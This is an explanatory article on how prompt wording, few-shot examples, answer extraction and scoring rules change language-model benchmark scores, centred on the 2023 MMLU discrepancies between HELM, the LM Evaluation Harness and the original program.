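# How prompt design varies across LLM capability evaluations and affects the comparability of results

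## What goes into an evaluation prompt

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Most capability evaluations of language models use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Each question has four options and one correct answer. Readers treat a result such as "72% on MMLU" like an exam mark, using it to judge a model or compare it with another.

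A language model takes in a string of text, the prompt, and someone has to write the part that surrounds each test item. This text can vary between evaluations, unlike an exam paper, which is the same for every student. Two evaluators can run the same model on the same items and get different scores because they wrote different prompts.

### From item to score

An evaluator first inserts the item into a prompt template, a fixed text with a gap in it. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie et al., 2024) defines a template as a function with one or more variables, which are filled in to produce a prompt. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, use the broader term "prompting strategy" for any procedure that turns a question into model input. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) adopts their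 definition.

The model then assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Under greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token. Otherwise it draws at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most probable one.

Next, an answer-extraction rule turns the output into something software can mark, for instance by searching the text for a letter from A to D. Some evaluators skip the generated text and compare the probabilities the model assigns to each option, as OpenAI's researchers did for multiple-choice tasks when they introduced GPT-3. Finally, the evaluator marks each answer right or wrong and averages the marks.

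### One item, four prompts

Here is a made-up item in the MMLU form, with nothing around it:

```
A train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 16:05. How long is the journey?
A. 65 minutes
B. 85 minutes
C. 125 minutes
D. 145 minutes
```

The correct answer is B, but nothing in the text asks for a letter. A model whose only training was to continue text might well add a fifth option or a second question. A chat model will probably answer, though the answer could be "B", "85 minutes" or a paragraph. An instruction narrows this down:

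```
Answer this multiple-choice question. Reply with one letter only.

A train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 16:05. How long is the journey?
A. 65 minutes
B. 85 minutes
C. 125 minutes
D. 145 minutes
Answer:
```

Schulhoff and colleagues call the core instruction the directive and list the output format ("one letter only") as a separate component. The closing "Answer:" is an answer cue. Evaluators sometimes add a role ("You are a careful mathematician") or put standing instructions into a system message, which the model receives before the item. The output format may also affect accuracy. Schulhoff and colleagues cite a study that found lower accuracy on some tasks when models had to structure their output, and a rebuttal that found flaws in the study and evidence that structure might improve accuracy.

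An evaluator can also show the model what to do:

```
A film starts at 19:50 and ends at 21:30. How long is the film?
A. 80 minutes
B. 90 minutes
C. 100 minutes
D. 130 minutes
Answer: C

A train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 16:05. How long is the journey?
A. 65 minutes
B. 85 minutes
C. 125 minutes
D. 145 minutes
Answer:
```

The solved item about the film is a few-shot example. A prompt with one such example is called "1-shot", a prompt with five is "5-shot", and a prompt with none is "zero-shot". Few-shot prompting became standard after *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) showed that GPT-3 could take on new tasks from examples in its prompt, without further training. The benefit varied widely between tasks. Adding few-shot examples raised GPT-3's accuracy from 64.3% to 71.2% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, and from 14.4% to 41.5% on WebQuestions, another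 set of factual questions. On LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, a single example in a fill-in-the-blank format lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.5%, but a larger set of examples raised it to 86.4%.

The last version asks for reasoning before the answer:

```
Answer this multiple-choice question. Think step by step, then give
the letter of your answer on the last line.

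A train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 16:05. How long is the journey?
A. 65 minutes
B. 85 minutes
C. 125 minutes
D. 145 minutes
```

Chain-of-thought prompting leads a model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced it with few-shot examples whose answers spelled out those steps. Later that year, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) dropped the examples and added "Let's think step by step" instead. Reasoning models, which came later, are trained to reason at length before answering, whether or not the prompt asks for it.

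Asking a model to reason can also cause the extraction rule to pick the wrong answer. If the rule takes the first capital letter from A to D, and the output begins "A journey from 14:40 to 16:05 lasts...", the extracted answer is A. Schulhoff and colleagues therefore suggest that searching for the last matching label may work better on output that includes reasoning. Kojima and colleagues sent the reasoning back to the model with a second prompt, which ended in a cue such as "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is", and took the first capital letter of the reply.

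The wording of that cue mattered. Kojima and colleagues tried a cue adapted to each task's answer format and, separately, the plain cue "The answer is". The table gives the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a 2022 model, on two sets of yes-or-no questions. The gains are differences between these accuracies.

| Task | Answer cue | Direct answer | With reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | adapted to the format | 12.7% | 54.8% | +42.1 |
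| StrategyQA | "The answer is" | 54.3% | 52.3% | −2.0 |
| Coin Flip | adapted to the format | 12.8% | 91.4% | +78.6 |
| Coin Flip | "The answer is" | 53.8% | 87.8% | +34.0 |

Guessing gets about half of all yes-or-no questions right, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain a score near 13%. The most likely explanation is that many outputs contained no "yes" or "no" for the rule to find. On StrategyQA, reasoning appears to raise the score by 42 points with one wording of the cue and to lower it slightly with the other.

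### The score as a function of its settings

All of these choices fit into one expression:

```
S(m; D, t, e, g, x) = (1/n) · Σ c( x( m_g( t(q_i, e) ) ), a_i )
```

Here *m* is the model, and *D* is the benchmark, with *n* questions *q_i* and their correct answers *a_i*. The template *t* combines a question with the few-shot examples *e*. The model runs on the resulting prompt under sampling settings *g*, and the extraction rule *x* is used to get an answer from the output. The value of *c* is 1 if the extracted answer matches *a_i* and 0 otherwise. When *g* involves random draws, the score *S* varies from run to run even with everything else fixed.

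The boundary between *m* and the settings is not obvious. Harding and Sharadin treat the model as its core function, which takes a list of tokens and assigns a score to every possible next token. They count everything else as "background conditions", including any hidden text that a company inserts before a user's first message. An outside evaluator who tests a commercial chat service may therefore not know all of *t*. Harding and Sharadin also allow that it makes sense to treat surrounding software as part of the model if it stays the same in every evaluation, and that very elaborate software arguably creates a new model.

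### Three kinds of comparability

Two scores are comparable if a difference between them can be attributed to the models rather than to how evaluators tested them. How strict the conditions for this are depends on the comparison. Here *p* denotes one whole setup (template, examples, sampling settings and extraction rule) and *p′* denotes another.

- Absolute scores are comparable across the two setups if each model gets the same score under both: S(m; p) = S(m; p′).
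- Gaps are comparable if the difference between any two models is the same under both, even though the scores themselves have moved.
- Rankings are comparable if the same model comes out ahead in every pair, whatever the size of the gap.

Each condition implies the ones below it, and none implies the ones above. Some invented scores for three models show how they come apart:

| Setup | Model K | Model L | Model M | Unchanged from the baseline |
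|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 55 | 40 | |
| Clearer instruction | 70 | 65 | 50 | gaps and ranking |
| Added examples | 78 | 62 | 41 | ranking |
| New answer cue | 61 | 66 | 43 | neither |

A reader who compares one model's score from its developer's report with another's from a rival's report needs absolute scores to be comparable, which is the most demanding condition. A single evaluator can avoid differences in setup by testing both models the same way, but the result may still not hold for other prompts.

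*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models on a summarization dataset with three versions of the prompt. More specific prompts consistently raised scores, but the rankings mostly held. *MÖVE* compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the number of model pairs that keep their order minus the number that swap, divided by the number of all pairs. The mean was 0.683. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so (ignoring ties) about 88 pairs kept their order and 17 swapped on average. The swaps were mainly among mid-range models with nearly equal scores, and the top and bottom groups remained separate. Any of the three prompts could therefore distinguish a strong model from a weak one, but none could reliably show whether the seventh model beats the eighth. Rankings are not always even this stable. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* showed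 that three programs ranked the same models differently on MMLU.

### Competence, performance and "trying"

Evaluators usually want to know whether a model can do the kind of task that the items represent, not just how it scored. Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, which is how that capacity shows on a given occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) adapts this distinction to language models. It defines performance as how closely a system's behavior meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite being competent because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models guard almost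 exclusively against mistaking good performance for competence.

A prompt can make a model do poorly on a test even when the model has the ability being tested. Hu and Frank, whose work Millière and Rathkopf discuss, tested whether models track grammatical agreement. They asked models which of two sentences was better English, and also compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the two sentences. The probabilities often gave better results, because the direct question also required models to state a judgment about grammar. Lampinen found a similar problem in a study in which humans had outperformed models on deeply nested sentences. The humans had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received a zero-shot prompt. When the prompt included a few examples, the models did as well as the humans or better.

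One response is to measure the probabilities a model assigns to text instead of relying on its prompted answers. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests that, if the distinction between competence and performance applies to these models at all, competence lies in those probabilities and performance in what the models do when prompted. Measuring probabilities works well for grammar. It is harder to apply to problems that a model solves only after long written reasoning, and developers of closed models do not always expose the probabilities.

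Another difficulty is deciding which demands are extraneous. Lewis and Mitchell gave models letter-string analogies in a scrambled alphabet, saw accuracy fall, and concluded that the models lacked a general capacity for analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which models did badly without a code interpreter, so the failure showed nothing about analogy. Both sides accept the scores but disagree about whether counting is part of the capability being tested, and rerunning the test would not settle that disagreement.

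To make the notion of capability precise enough to test, Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability if, under some background conditions, including the prompt, it would reliably succeed *if it tried*. They borrow the "if it tried" condition from philosophical work on human abilities. They don't count reliable success alone as a capability because a prompt can produce right answers by accident. For example, if a prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, the model outputs the correct answer without adding the numbers.

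A model is "trying" here if aiming at the task is the best explanation of its output, which doesn't require it to have intentions. Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioral test for this. The output should change when the evaluator changes something that matters to the task (24 in place of 23) and stay the same when the change is irrelevant ("the sum of 23 and 34" in place of "23 + 34"). An evaluator would run many questions under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that fail the test, and credit the model with the capability if it reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set.

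On this account, few-shot examples help get the model to attempt the intended task at all, while chain-of-thought prompting raises its chance of success once it does. The LAMBADA result fits the claim about few-shot examples. According to Brown and colleagues, an ordinary language model has no way to determine that the passage must end with exactly one more word, and the examples let it infer this.

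On a strict reading, however, this test can hide prompt sensitivity, the extent to which a score changes when the prompt changes but the task does not. Suppose a model answers B when the options are labeled "A." to "D.", and C when they are labeled "(A)" to "(D)". The change is irrelevant to the task, so neither answer counts as an attempt, and the evaluator discards both. The assessment then leaves out the model's prompt sensitivity, which arguably should count against the model. Harding and Sharadin partly guard against this by treating the evidence as weaker the more outputs the evaluator discards. They also concede that for some tasks, such as translation, any change to the input may be relevant.

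A score is evidence for or against a capability only given some view of how the prompt affected it. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that benchmark results are inferences, although evaluators often present them as direct measurements. A low score on items like the train question under the "one letter only" prompt would be strong evidence against the claim that the model answers such questions correctly when it must reply at once. It would be much weaker evidence against the claim that the model can work out travel times, because that claim also covers other prompts, including one that leaves room for reasoning. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across evaluation conditions, so success under a single favorable prompt would not be enough to show it.

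Evaluators face the same choice when they compare models. Harding and Sharadin argue that a shared prompt can be unfair because it may hinder one model more than another. They argue that each model should be tested under the conditions in which it does best, provided it is really attempting the task. HELM, a widely used set of evaluations from Stanford, uses the same prompts for every model. Its developers accepted that tailored prompts would give better results and might change how the models ranked, but they regarded prompts as part of how users behave. Harding and Sharadin reply that a claim about what a model can do is separate from a claim about what people can do with it.

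## One benchmark, three programs: the MMLU scores of 2023

In February 2023 Meta published LLaMA, a family of language models that outside researchers could run. The accompanying paper, *LLaMA* (2023), reported a 5-shot MMLU score of 63.4% for the largest model, LLaMA-65B. A few months later, Hugging Face's public Open LLM Leaderboard listed the same model at 48.8%, behind Falcon-40B, a smaller model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

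Users of the leaderboard asked for an explanation in a discussion thread titled *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*. One person suggested that the cause was LLaMA's prompts, which Meta had not disclosed. Another had tried HELM and got a score close to the paper's. The person who had set up MMLU for the LLaMA paper then posted the prompt, which was an ordinary one with the question, four lettered options and "Answer:".

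Some participants thought the discrepancy hardly mattered because every model on the leaderboard received the same prompt, so the order of the models should hold even if the absolute scores were off. The leaderboard's scores came from the LM Evaluation Harness, a library from the non-profit lab EleutherAI. A participant from the Harness side agreed that the choice shouldn't matter, and said it would be "a condemnation of our eval benchmarks" if it did.

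Hugging Face then ran eight models through three programs: the Harness, HELM, and the original program from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, which Meta had adapted for its paper. All three used the same questions and the same five examples per prompt, although the order of the examples may have differed.

### Three prompts, three scoring rules

Each prompt contains the question, the options labeled "A." to "D." and a final "Answer:". Only the text around these parts differs:

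| Part of the prompt | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic line ("The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about...") | yes | yes, with an extra space | no |
| "Question:" before the question | no | yes | yes |
| "Choices:" before the options | no | no | yes |

The programs differ much more in what they do after "Answer:". Take the train question from the previous section, where B (85 minutes) is correct, and suppose that a model assigns these invented probabilities to the next token:

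| Next token | "The" | B | C | A | D | all others together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The original program uses *letter scoring*, which compares the probabilities of the four answer letters and ignores every other token. If the correct answer is B and B is the most probable of the four, the model is marked correct, even if it would have generated "The" without that restriction.

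HELM uses *text scoring*, in which the model must generate the correct answer's letter. Here the most probable token is "The", so the model scores zero.

The Harness, in the version behind the leaderboard's first scores, used *full-answer scoring*. It computed how probable each complete answer was as a continuation of the prompt, and took the most probable one as the model's choice. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y* made up of *m* tokens, the calculation is:

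```
log P(y | x) = Σ log p( y_i | x, y_1, ..., y_(i-1) ),   i = 1, ..., m
```

Accounts differ on what *y* contained. Hugging Face describes it as the letter plus the text ("B. 85 minutes"). The Harness side of the thread and *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, by the library's developers, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), describe it as the text alone ("85 minutes"). The developers are more likely to be right about their own program. On either account, the wording of the options directly affects the result, which it does not when a program compares only letters.

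A sum of logarithms also favors short answers, because every additional token lowers it. An answer of four tokens with a probability of 0.5 each has a total probability of 0.0625. It loses to an answer of two tokens with a probability of 0.3 each, which has a total of 0.09, even though its individual tokens are more probable. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens makes the four-token answer win (−0.69 against −1.20 per token). Biderman and colleagues list two other corrections, which are dividing by the length in bytes and subtracting the log-probability that the answer has without the question. An evaluator who reports "full-answer scoring" without naming the correction therefore hasn't fully specified the scoring rule.

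### How two models changed places

The eight models are out of date, but the comparison still clearly shows how one benchmark can give conflicting results. Scores are percentages, and the last column is in percentage points.

| Model | HELM | Harness | Original | Harness minus original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.7 | 48.8 | 63.6 | −14.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.3 | 45.7 | 58.4 | −12.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 57.1 | 52.7 | 55.8 | −3.1 |
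| LLaMA-13B | 47.1 | 37.7 | 47.0 | −9.3 |
| LLaMA-7B | 33.9 | 34.2 | 35.1 | −0.9 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 27.5 | 34.0 | 26.9 | +7.1 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 25.6 | 33.3 | 26.2 | +7.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 27.8 | 35.0 | 25.4 | +9.6 |

LLaMA-65B leads Falcon-40B by 7.8 points on the original program and by 6.6 on HELM, but trails it by 3.9 on the Harness. Each program evaluated all eight models the same way, so giving every model the same prompt does not guarantee that their ranking will hold across programs.

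The Harness also narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 38 points on the original program to 19, because it gave the strongest models lower scores and the weakest models higher ones. RedPajama, GPT-NeoX and Falcon-7B score about 25% on the original program, as expected from guessing, but 33% to 35% on the Harness.

Biderman and colleagues concluded from GPT-NeoX's outputs that it scored at chance because it failed to follow the letter format. They also tested it on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. It got 26.5% right when it had to choose a letter from a list, and 72.4% when the prompt gave only the question and the program compared the answer texts. Letter scoring can measure a model's knowledge only if the model can connect letters with options. Biderman and colleagues suggest that researchers might have concluded that GPT-NeoX's training data was worthless if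 the letter format had been standard from the start.

Stronger models can already make that connection, so they have little to gain from full-answer scoring. It can also lower their scores, because the probability of a text depends on its length and on how common its phrasing is, as well as on whether it answers the question. This is probably why full-answer scoring raised GPT-NeoX's score but lowered LLaMA-65B's.

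### Wording or scoring rule?

The original program and HELM word their prompts almost identically, and their scores never differ by more than 2.4 points. The scoring rules cannot fully explain this difference. If the correct letter is the most probable token overall, it is also the most probable of the four letters. HELM's text scoring therefore cannot give a higher score than the original program's letter scoring if the prompts are identical and the model always chooses the most probable token. Yet Falcon-40B scored 1.3 points higher on HELM, and Falcon-7B scored 2.4 points higher.

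The added "Question:" may be responsible, but details outside the wording may be too. Five examples can make a prompt too long for a model, so the program has to cut part of it. The person who ran MMLU for LLaMA warned that scores depend on the length limit. The averaging method also matters. The official MMLU script averages over all questions, and according to Biderman and colleagues, the result can differ by several points from an unweighted average of the 57 subjects.

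The Harness changed the wording and the scoring rule together, so the 2023 runs cannot separate the two. Biderman and colleagues later did this with a partly different set of models. They kept the MMLU prompt fixed, without few-shot examples, and changed only the strings whose probabilities the program compared:

| Model | Full answers | Letters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 27.6% | 24.5% | +3.1 |
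| Falcon-7B | 29.1% | 25.4% | +3.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 39.8% | 41.3% | −1.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3% | 58.6% | −10.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 59.7% | 67.1% | −7.4 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 0.8 points. As in 2023, weak models gain and strong ones lose, so the scoring rule alone can produce this pattern. The gains are smaller than in 2023, when GPT-NeoX and Falcon-7B gained 7.1 and 9.6 points. The rest of those gains may come from the few-shot examples or the wording.

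Model strength doesn't fully explain the losses either. LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B score within three points of each other on the original program, but LLaMA-30B lost 12.7 points on the Harness, while Falcon-40B lost only 3.1. A fault in the Harness probably contributed. In another thread, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, users reported that the leaderboard's version of the library tokenized text in a way that disadvantaged LLaMA models. They wrote that a later version raised the scores of LLaMA-based models by about five points on average.

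Such a fault can arise when a program tokenizes the prompt and the answer separately and then joins them. The resulting tokens may differ from those produced by tokenizing the whole text at once, and the model may rarely have seen that sequence in training. The evidence suggests that the scoring rule caused most of LLaMA-65B's 15-point drop, that the tokenization fault added to it, and that the wording had a smaller effect. None of these runs measured the three effects separately.

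The LLaMA paper may also have mixed scoring rules. Its MMLU table lists GPT-NeoX-20B at 33.6%, close to the 33.3% that Hugging Face got from the Harness and far from the 26.2% on the original program. Biderman and colleagues note that GPT-NeoX's developers used full-answer scoring when they released the model. If Meta copied their number, its table compares letter scores for LLaMA with a full-answer score for GPT-NeoX. LLaMA-7B leads GPT-NeoX by 1.5 points in that table, but by 8.9 points on the original program.

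### The 2024 rerun on HELM

Hugging Face had compared programs on a few open models. In 2024, Mai and Liang's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* checked developers' published scores for 25 models, including closed ones. They ran every test question in all 57 subjects, with the same five examples per subject for every model. They used text scoring because many companies' interfaces no longer gave outsiders the token probabilities that letter scoring needs. The table shows some of the results.

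| Model | Published | HELM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.8% | 84.6% | −2.2 |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 86.4% | 82.4% | −4.0 |
| PaLM 2 Unicorn | 81.2% | 78.6% | −2.6 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 79.5% | 79.3% | −0.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 78.5% | 73.5% | −5.0 |
| Mixtral (8x22B) | 77.6% | 77.8% | +0.2 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 71.8% | 70.0% | −1.8 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 68.9% | 69.5% | +0.6 |
| Gemma (7B) | 64.3% | 66.1% | +1.8 |
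| Mistral v0.1 (7B) | 60.1% | 56.6% | −3.5 |

Of the 17 models with downloadable weights, all but Mistral 7B scored within two points of their published score on HELM, and 13 scored slightly higher than published. All eight closed models scored lower, by 1.4 to 5.0 points. These differences changed some rankings. In the published scores, PaLM 2 Unicorn is ahead of Llama 3 (70B) and Claude 2.1 is ahead of Mixtral (8x22B), but on HELM both orders are reversed.

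Closed models' scores may fall further because their developers use prompts that suit them especially well. Mai and Liang point out that many developers published too little about their prompts for anyone to recreate them, and that the GPT-4 and PaLM 2 papers reported tests of internal versions that outsiders could not use. They also object to comparisons across prompting methods, such as Google's comparison of Gemini Ultra with GPT-4. Gemini Pro soon had three different 5-shot scores: 71.8% from Google, 70.0% from HELM, and 65.2% from Akter and colleagues, an independent group.

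The 5.0-point drop for Claude 2.1 may partly reflect a difference in prompting method. A table in *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its own models, also gives 78.5% for Claude 2 and labels it a 5-shot result with chain-of-thought prompting. If the published figure for Claude 2.1 came from the same method, HELM compared answers given after reasoning with answers given at once. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) lists results for both methods, and reasoning adds 1.4 to 2.5 points for the three Claude 3 models. An effect of that size would explain only part of Claude 2.1's drop. Reasoning cannot explain the drop for GPT-4, because the Gemini table labels GPT-4's 86.4% as an ordinary 5-shot score.

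### When the same prompt cannot go to every model

Mai and Liang wanted to give all models the same prompt but had to reformat it for Claude. Anthropic's interface returned an error for Claude 2 models unless the prompt marked the speakers as "Human" and "Assistant".

Claude 3 accepted the standard prompt, but it replied in complete sentences, even after five examples that each ended in a single letter. Text scoring would have marked many of those replies wrong even when the answer was correct, so Mai and Liang added the instruction "Answer with only a single letter." A participant in *MMLU blog post discussion*, a thread about Hugging Face's findings, had called HELM's method broken because most models answer conversationally, which makes a letter a strange thing to expect as the first token.

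Giving two models the same prompt does not guarantee that they take the same test. Five solved questions lead a model trained only to continue text to answer with a letter, but they did not have that effect on Claude 3, which Anthropic had trained for conversation. Mai and Liang therefore changed the wording only as much as needed to get a letter, and kept the questions, the examples and the required answer the same.

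That is a sensible compromise, but it depends on the evaluator noticing the problem. Claude 3's full sentences were easy to notice. A model that answered only 3% of the questions with a sentence could lose up to three points, more than the difference between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 on HELM, without anyone noticing that its prompt needed changing.

### The repair, and practice since

Contributors to the Harness fixed the 2023 discrepancy with two code changes, after which the Harness scored MMLU much as the original program did. LLaMA-65B rose to 63.7%, against 63.4% in Meta's paper. Early results for LLaMA-13B matched the paper at 46.9%, while LLaMA-7B still scored lower, at 32.2% against 35.1%. Hugging Face then updated the leaderboard.

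Letter scoring prevailed even though no one had shown it to be the best method. Hugging Face suspected that it helps weak models too much, since it rules out every answer except the four letters. Biderman and colleagues describe the Harness's practical policy of following whatever procedure most model developers agree on or, failing that, the benchmark's official program. One reason they give is that outsiders often cannot rerun a developer's model, so they have to copy the developer's method to get comparable scores. OLMES, a later standard, sets out such choices in writing.

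The repair aligned one library with one convention, but other methods remained in use. In *MMLU doesn't match on lm-evaluation-harness*, a user named yixinsong asked in 2024 why a 1.7-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face scored differently on the Harness than on Hugging Face's own evaluation library. The model's developers replied that they had scored full answers instead of letters. In *MMLU evaluation setting*, another user, jordane95, said the team behind the training dataset FineWeb had made a similar switch because full-answer scoring was more stable for small models. The team later reported that it had also tried listing the options and scoring the letter together with the full text, which generally did worse than either pure method. In 2023, Hugging Face had described this combination as the Harness's rule.

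Developers of larger models moved toward prompts that ask for written reasoning. Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum* cites a score of 88.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and notes that OpenAI's program uses zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting. The *LLaMA* scores of a year earlier came from prompts with five examples and no written reasoning, yet both kinds of result are called "MMLU".

Reports from 2025 and 2026 still use different methods. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a private program that presents the five examples as earlier turns of a conversation. The program takes the model's most probable token, or the most probable of the four letters if that token is not a valid letter. This is in effect letter scoring with some tolerance for stray spaces. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) still describes comparing the four letters after "Answer:" as the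 standard protocol for MMLU.

*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) defends comparing probabilities for multiple-choice tests in general, arguing that the method needs no rule for extracting an answer from conversational text and gives the same result on every run. Verma (2026) supports the first point in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, where scoring one fixed set of answers to grade-school math problems with three extraction rules gave 54.6%, 87.9% and 90.4%.

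A repeatable score can still be badly wrong, however. Verma also tested one model, recorded as Qwen3-14B, on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways:

| Prompt | Scoring | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat format, zero-shot | generated text | 77.2% |
| Chat format, 5-shot | generated text | 75.2% |
| Plain text, 5-shot | letter probabilities | 75.8% |
| Chat format | letter probabilities at the first position | 21.1% |

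The last result is worse than guessing. The program looked for a letter at the start of the reply, but in the chat format the model did not reliably put one there. Verma repeated the comparison between generated text and letter probabilities on other models, also in the chat format. The gap was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so an evaluator who checked the method only on Mistral would have had little reason to doubt it.

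## Which worked examples the model sees: the HELM and delimiter experiments

The three MMLU programs of 2023 all showed the models the same five solved questions. Evaluators who agree on a template and a scoring rule still have to decide how many examples to show, which ones, in what order, and what to put between them, and the label "5-shot" specifies only the number.

Examples serve as the instruction for a model trained only to continue text. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced HELM, reports a test in which the maximum number of examples was set to 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Accuracy clearly rose with the first example, and some models scored 0% without it. Further examples brought no consistent benefit, which suggests that the first one mainly taught the format. The exception was CNN/DailyMail, a news summarization dataset, where almost all models did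 better with no examples. HELM's developers suspect that the dataset's poor reference summaries misled the models.

A model trained to follow instructions can learn the format from one sentence, so it has less need for examples. In a sample prompt in OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide, the instructions already tell the model to label product reviews with one of three words. The examples show where the boundaries between the labels lie. One review that calls the battery life okay and the ear pads cheap is labeled "Neutral", though "Negative" would also be defensible. Such conventions can matter a lot. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 sorted Amazon reviews into five levels with 76.77% accuracy without examples and 91.29% with 30.

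Correct examples can also lower accuracy. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 labeled sentences before each sentiment question. They then replaced some with negated versions, such as a sentence labeled negative that used "I can't say" to deny that a film is wonderful. Every label was correct and the prompt stated the task explicitly, but accuracy fell in several model families, in some cases below the zero-shot score. They chose these examples to differ from the test items, so randomly drawn examples should do less harm.

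### HELM's three draws

Brown and colleagues drew new examples for each item when they tested GPT-3. HELM's developers instead used one set for all the items in a benchmark, because someone with only a few examples would have to reuse them. They picked the set more or less at random from the training data, but made sure it covered different classes in classification tasks. To see how much the choice of set affected scores, they ran every evaluation with three sets and recorded the range (the best score minus the worst).

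For 24 of 28 models, the median range across benchmarks was below 0.03, or three points on a percentage scale. But the range was much larger on the open-book version of NaturalQuestions, which supplies a passage with each question. The median range across models there was 0.173, and the GPT-3 model davinci scored 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 with the three sets of worked examples.

These are F1 scores, which measure word overlap between an answer and a reference answer. If *p* is the share of the answer's words that match the reference and *r* is the share of the reference's words that the answer includes, F1 is 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*). Suppose the reference is "Isaac Newton" and the model writes "Isaac Newton discovered it in 1687". Then *p* is 1/3 and *r* is 1, so this correct answer scores only 0.5. Examples that don't show how long answers should be could therefore lower a model's score considerably,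 which may partly explain davinci's result.

Testing only three sets of examples also understates how far scores can move. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected range is about 1.7 standard deviations for three sets and 2.8 for eight. A three-point range in HELM's test would therefore become about five points with eight sets.

### One character between the examples

*A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 finding by Lu and colleagues that reordering the same examples can change accuracy a great deal, and that the best order for one model often fails on another. Later work by Bertsch and colleagues found that order matters much less when a prompt contains hundreds of examples.

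In their own experiment, Su and colleagues changed only the character that separates one example from the next. They tried a line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols on MMLU, on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. All the models date from 2024. The table gives accuracy in percent and the spread between the best and worst scores in percentage points.

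| Model | MMLU, worst | MMLU, best | MMLU spread | ARC-Challenge spread | CommonsenseQA spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7 | 52.0 | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1 | 65.0 | 25.0 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8 | 60.2 | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.2 | 80.2 | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0 | 78.6 | 45.6 | – | – |

(Su and colleagues' summary gives 23.5 points for Qwen on MMLU, but their full results include a lower score, with the dollar sign.)

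A spread depends only on the highest and lowest scores. Gemma's 16.4-point spread on CommonsenseQA shrinks to 2.4 points if the question mark is excluded from the delimiters. On MMLU, each model's scores are more evenly scattered, so a single odd character does not explain the spread.

In Su and colleagues' full MMLU results, the character that separates the worked examples can reverse the order of models of similar strength, but it did not bring a small model level with a much larger one. Among the three small models, Qwen leads with 25 of the 30 characters and Gemma with the other five, including the line break. Llama-3.1-8B never leads, although it beats Gemma with nine characters. Llama-3.1-70B beats all three with every character. These results don't fully support Su and colleagues' claim that the choice of character can put any model in the lead.

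Part of the effect may come from scoring. Su and colleagues put the examples and the question into a chat message and, for the open models, compared token probabilities. Verma's MMLU test showed that this method can fail badly when a chat model does not begin its reply with a letter. GPT-4o's interface gave no probabilities, so Su and colleagues extracted letters from its replies with a rule they had to rewrite after the Harness's own rule failed. GPT-4o's 33% score with the question mark is more likely to reflect a failure to extract its answers than an inability to answer correctly.

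Su and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, on ordinary instruction data. Its MMLU scores ranged only from 57.0% to 58.1% across the 30 characters, all above the best score of the 8B model. Training with randomly varied separators gave a spread of 2.2 points, no improvement on the 1.1 points from ordinary data. It is unclear whether fine-tuning removed the sensitivity or this model never had it.

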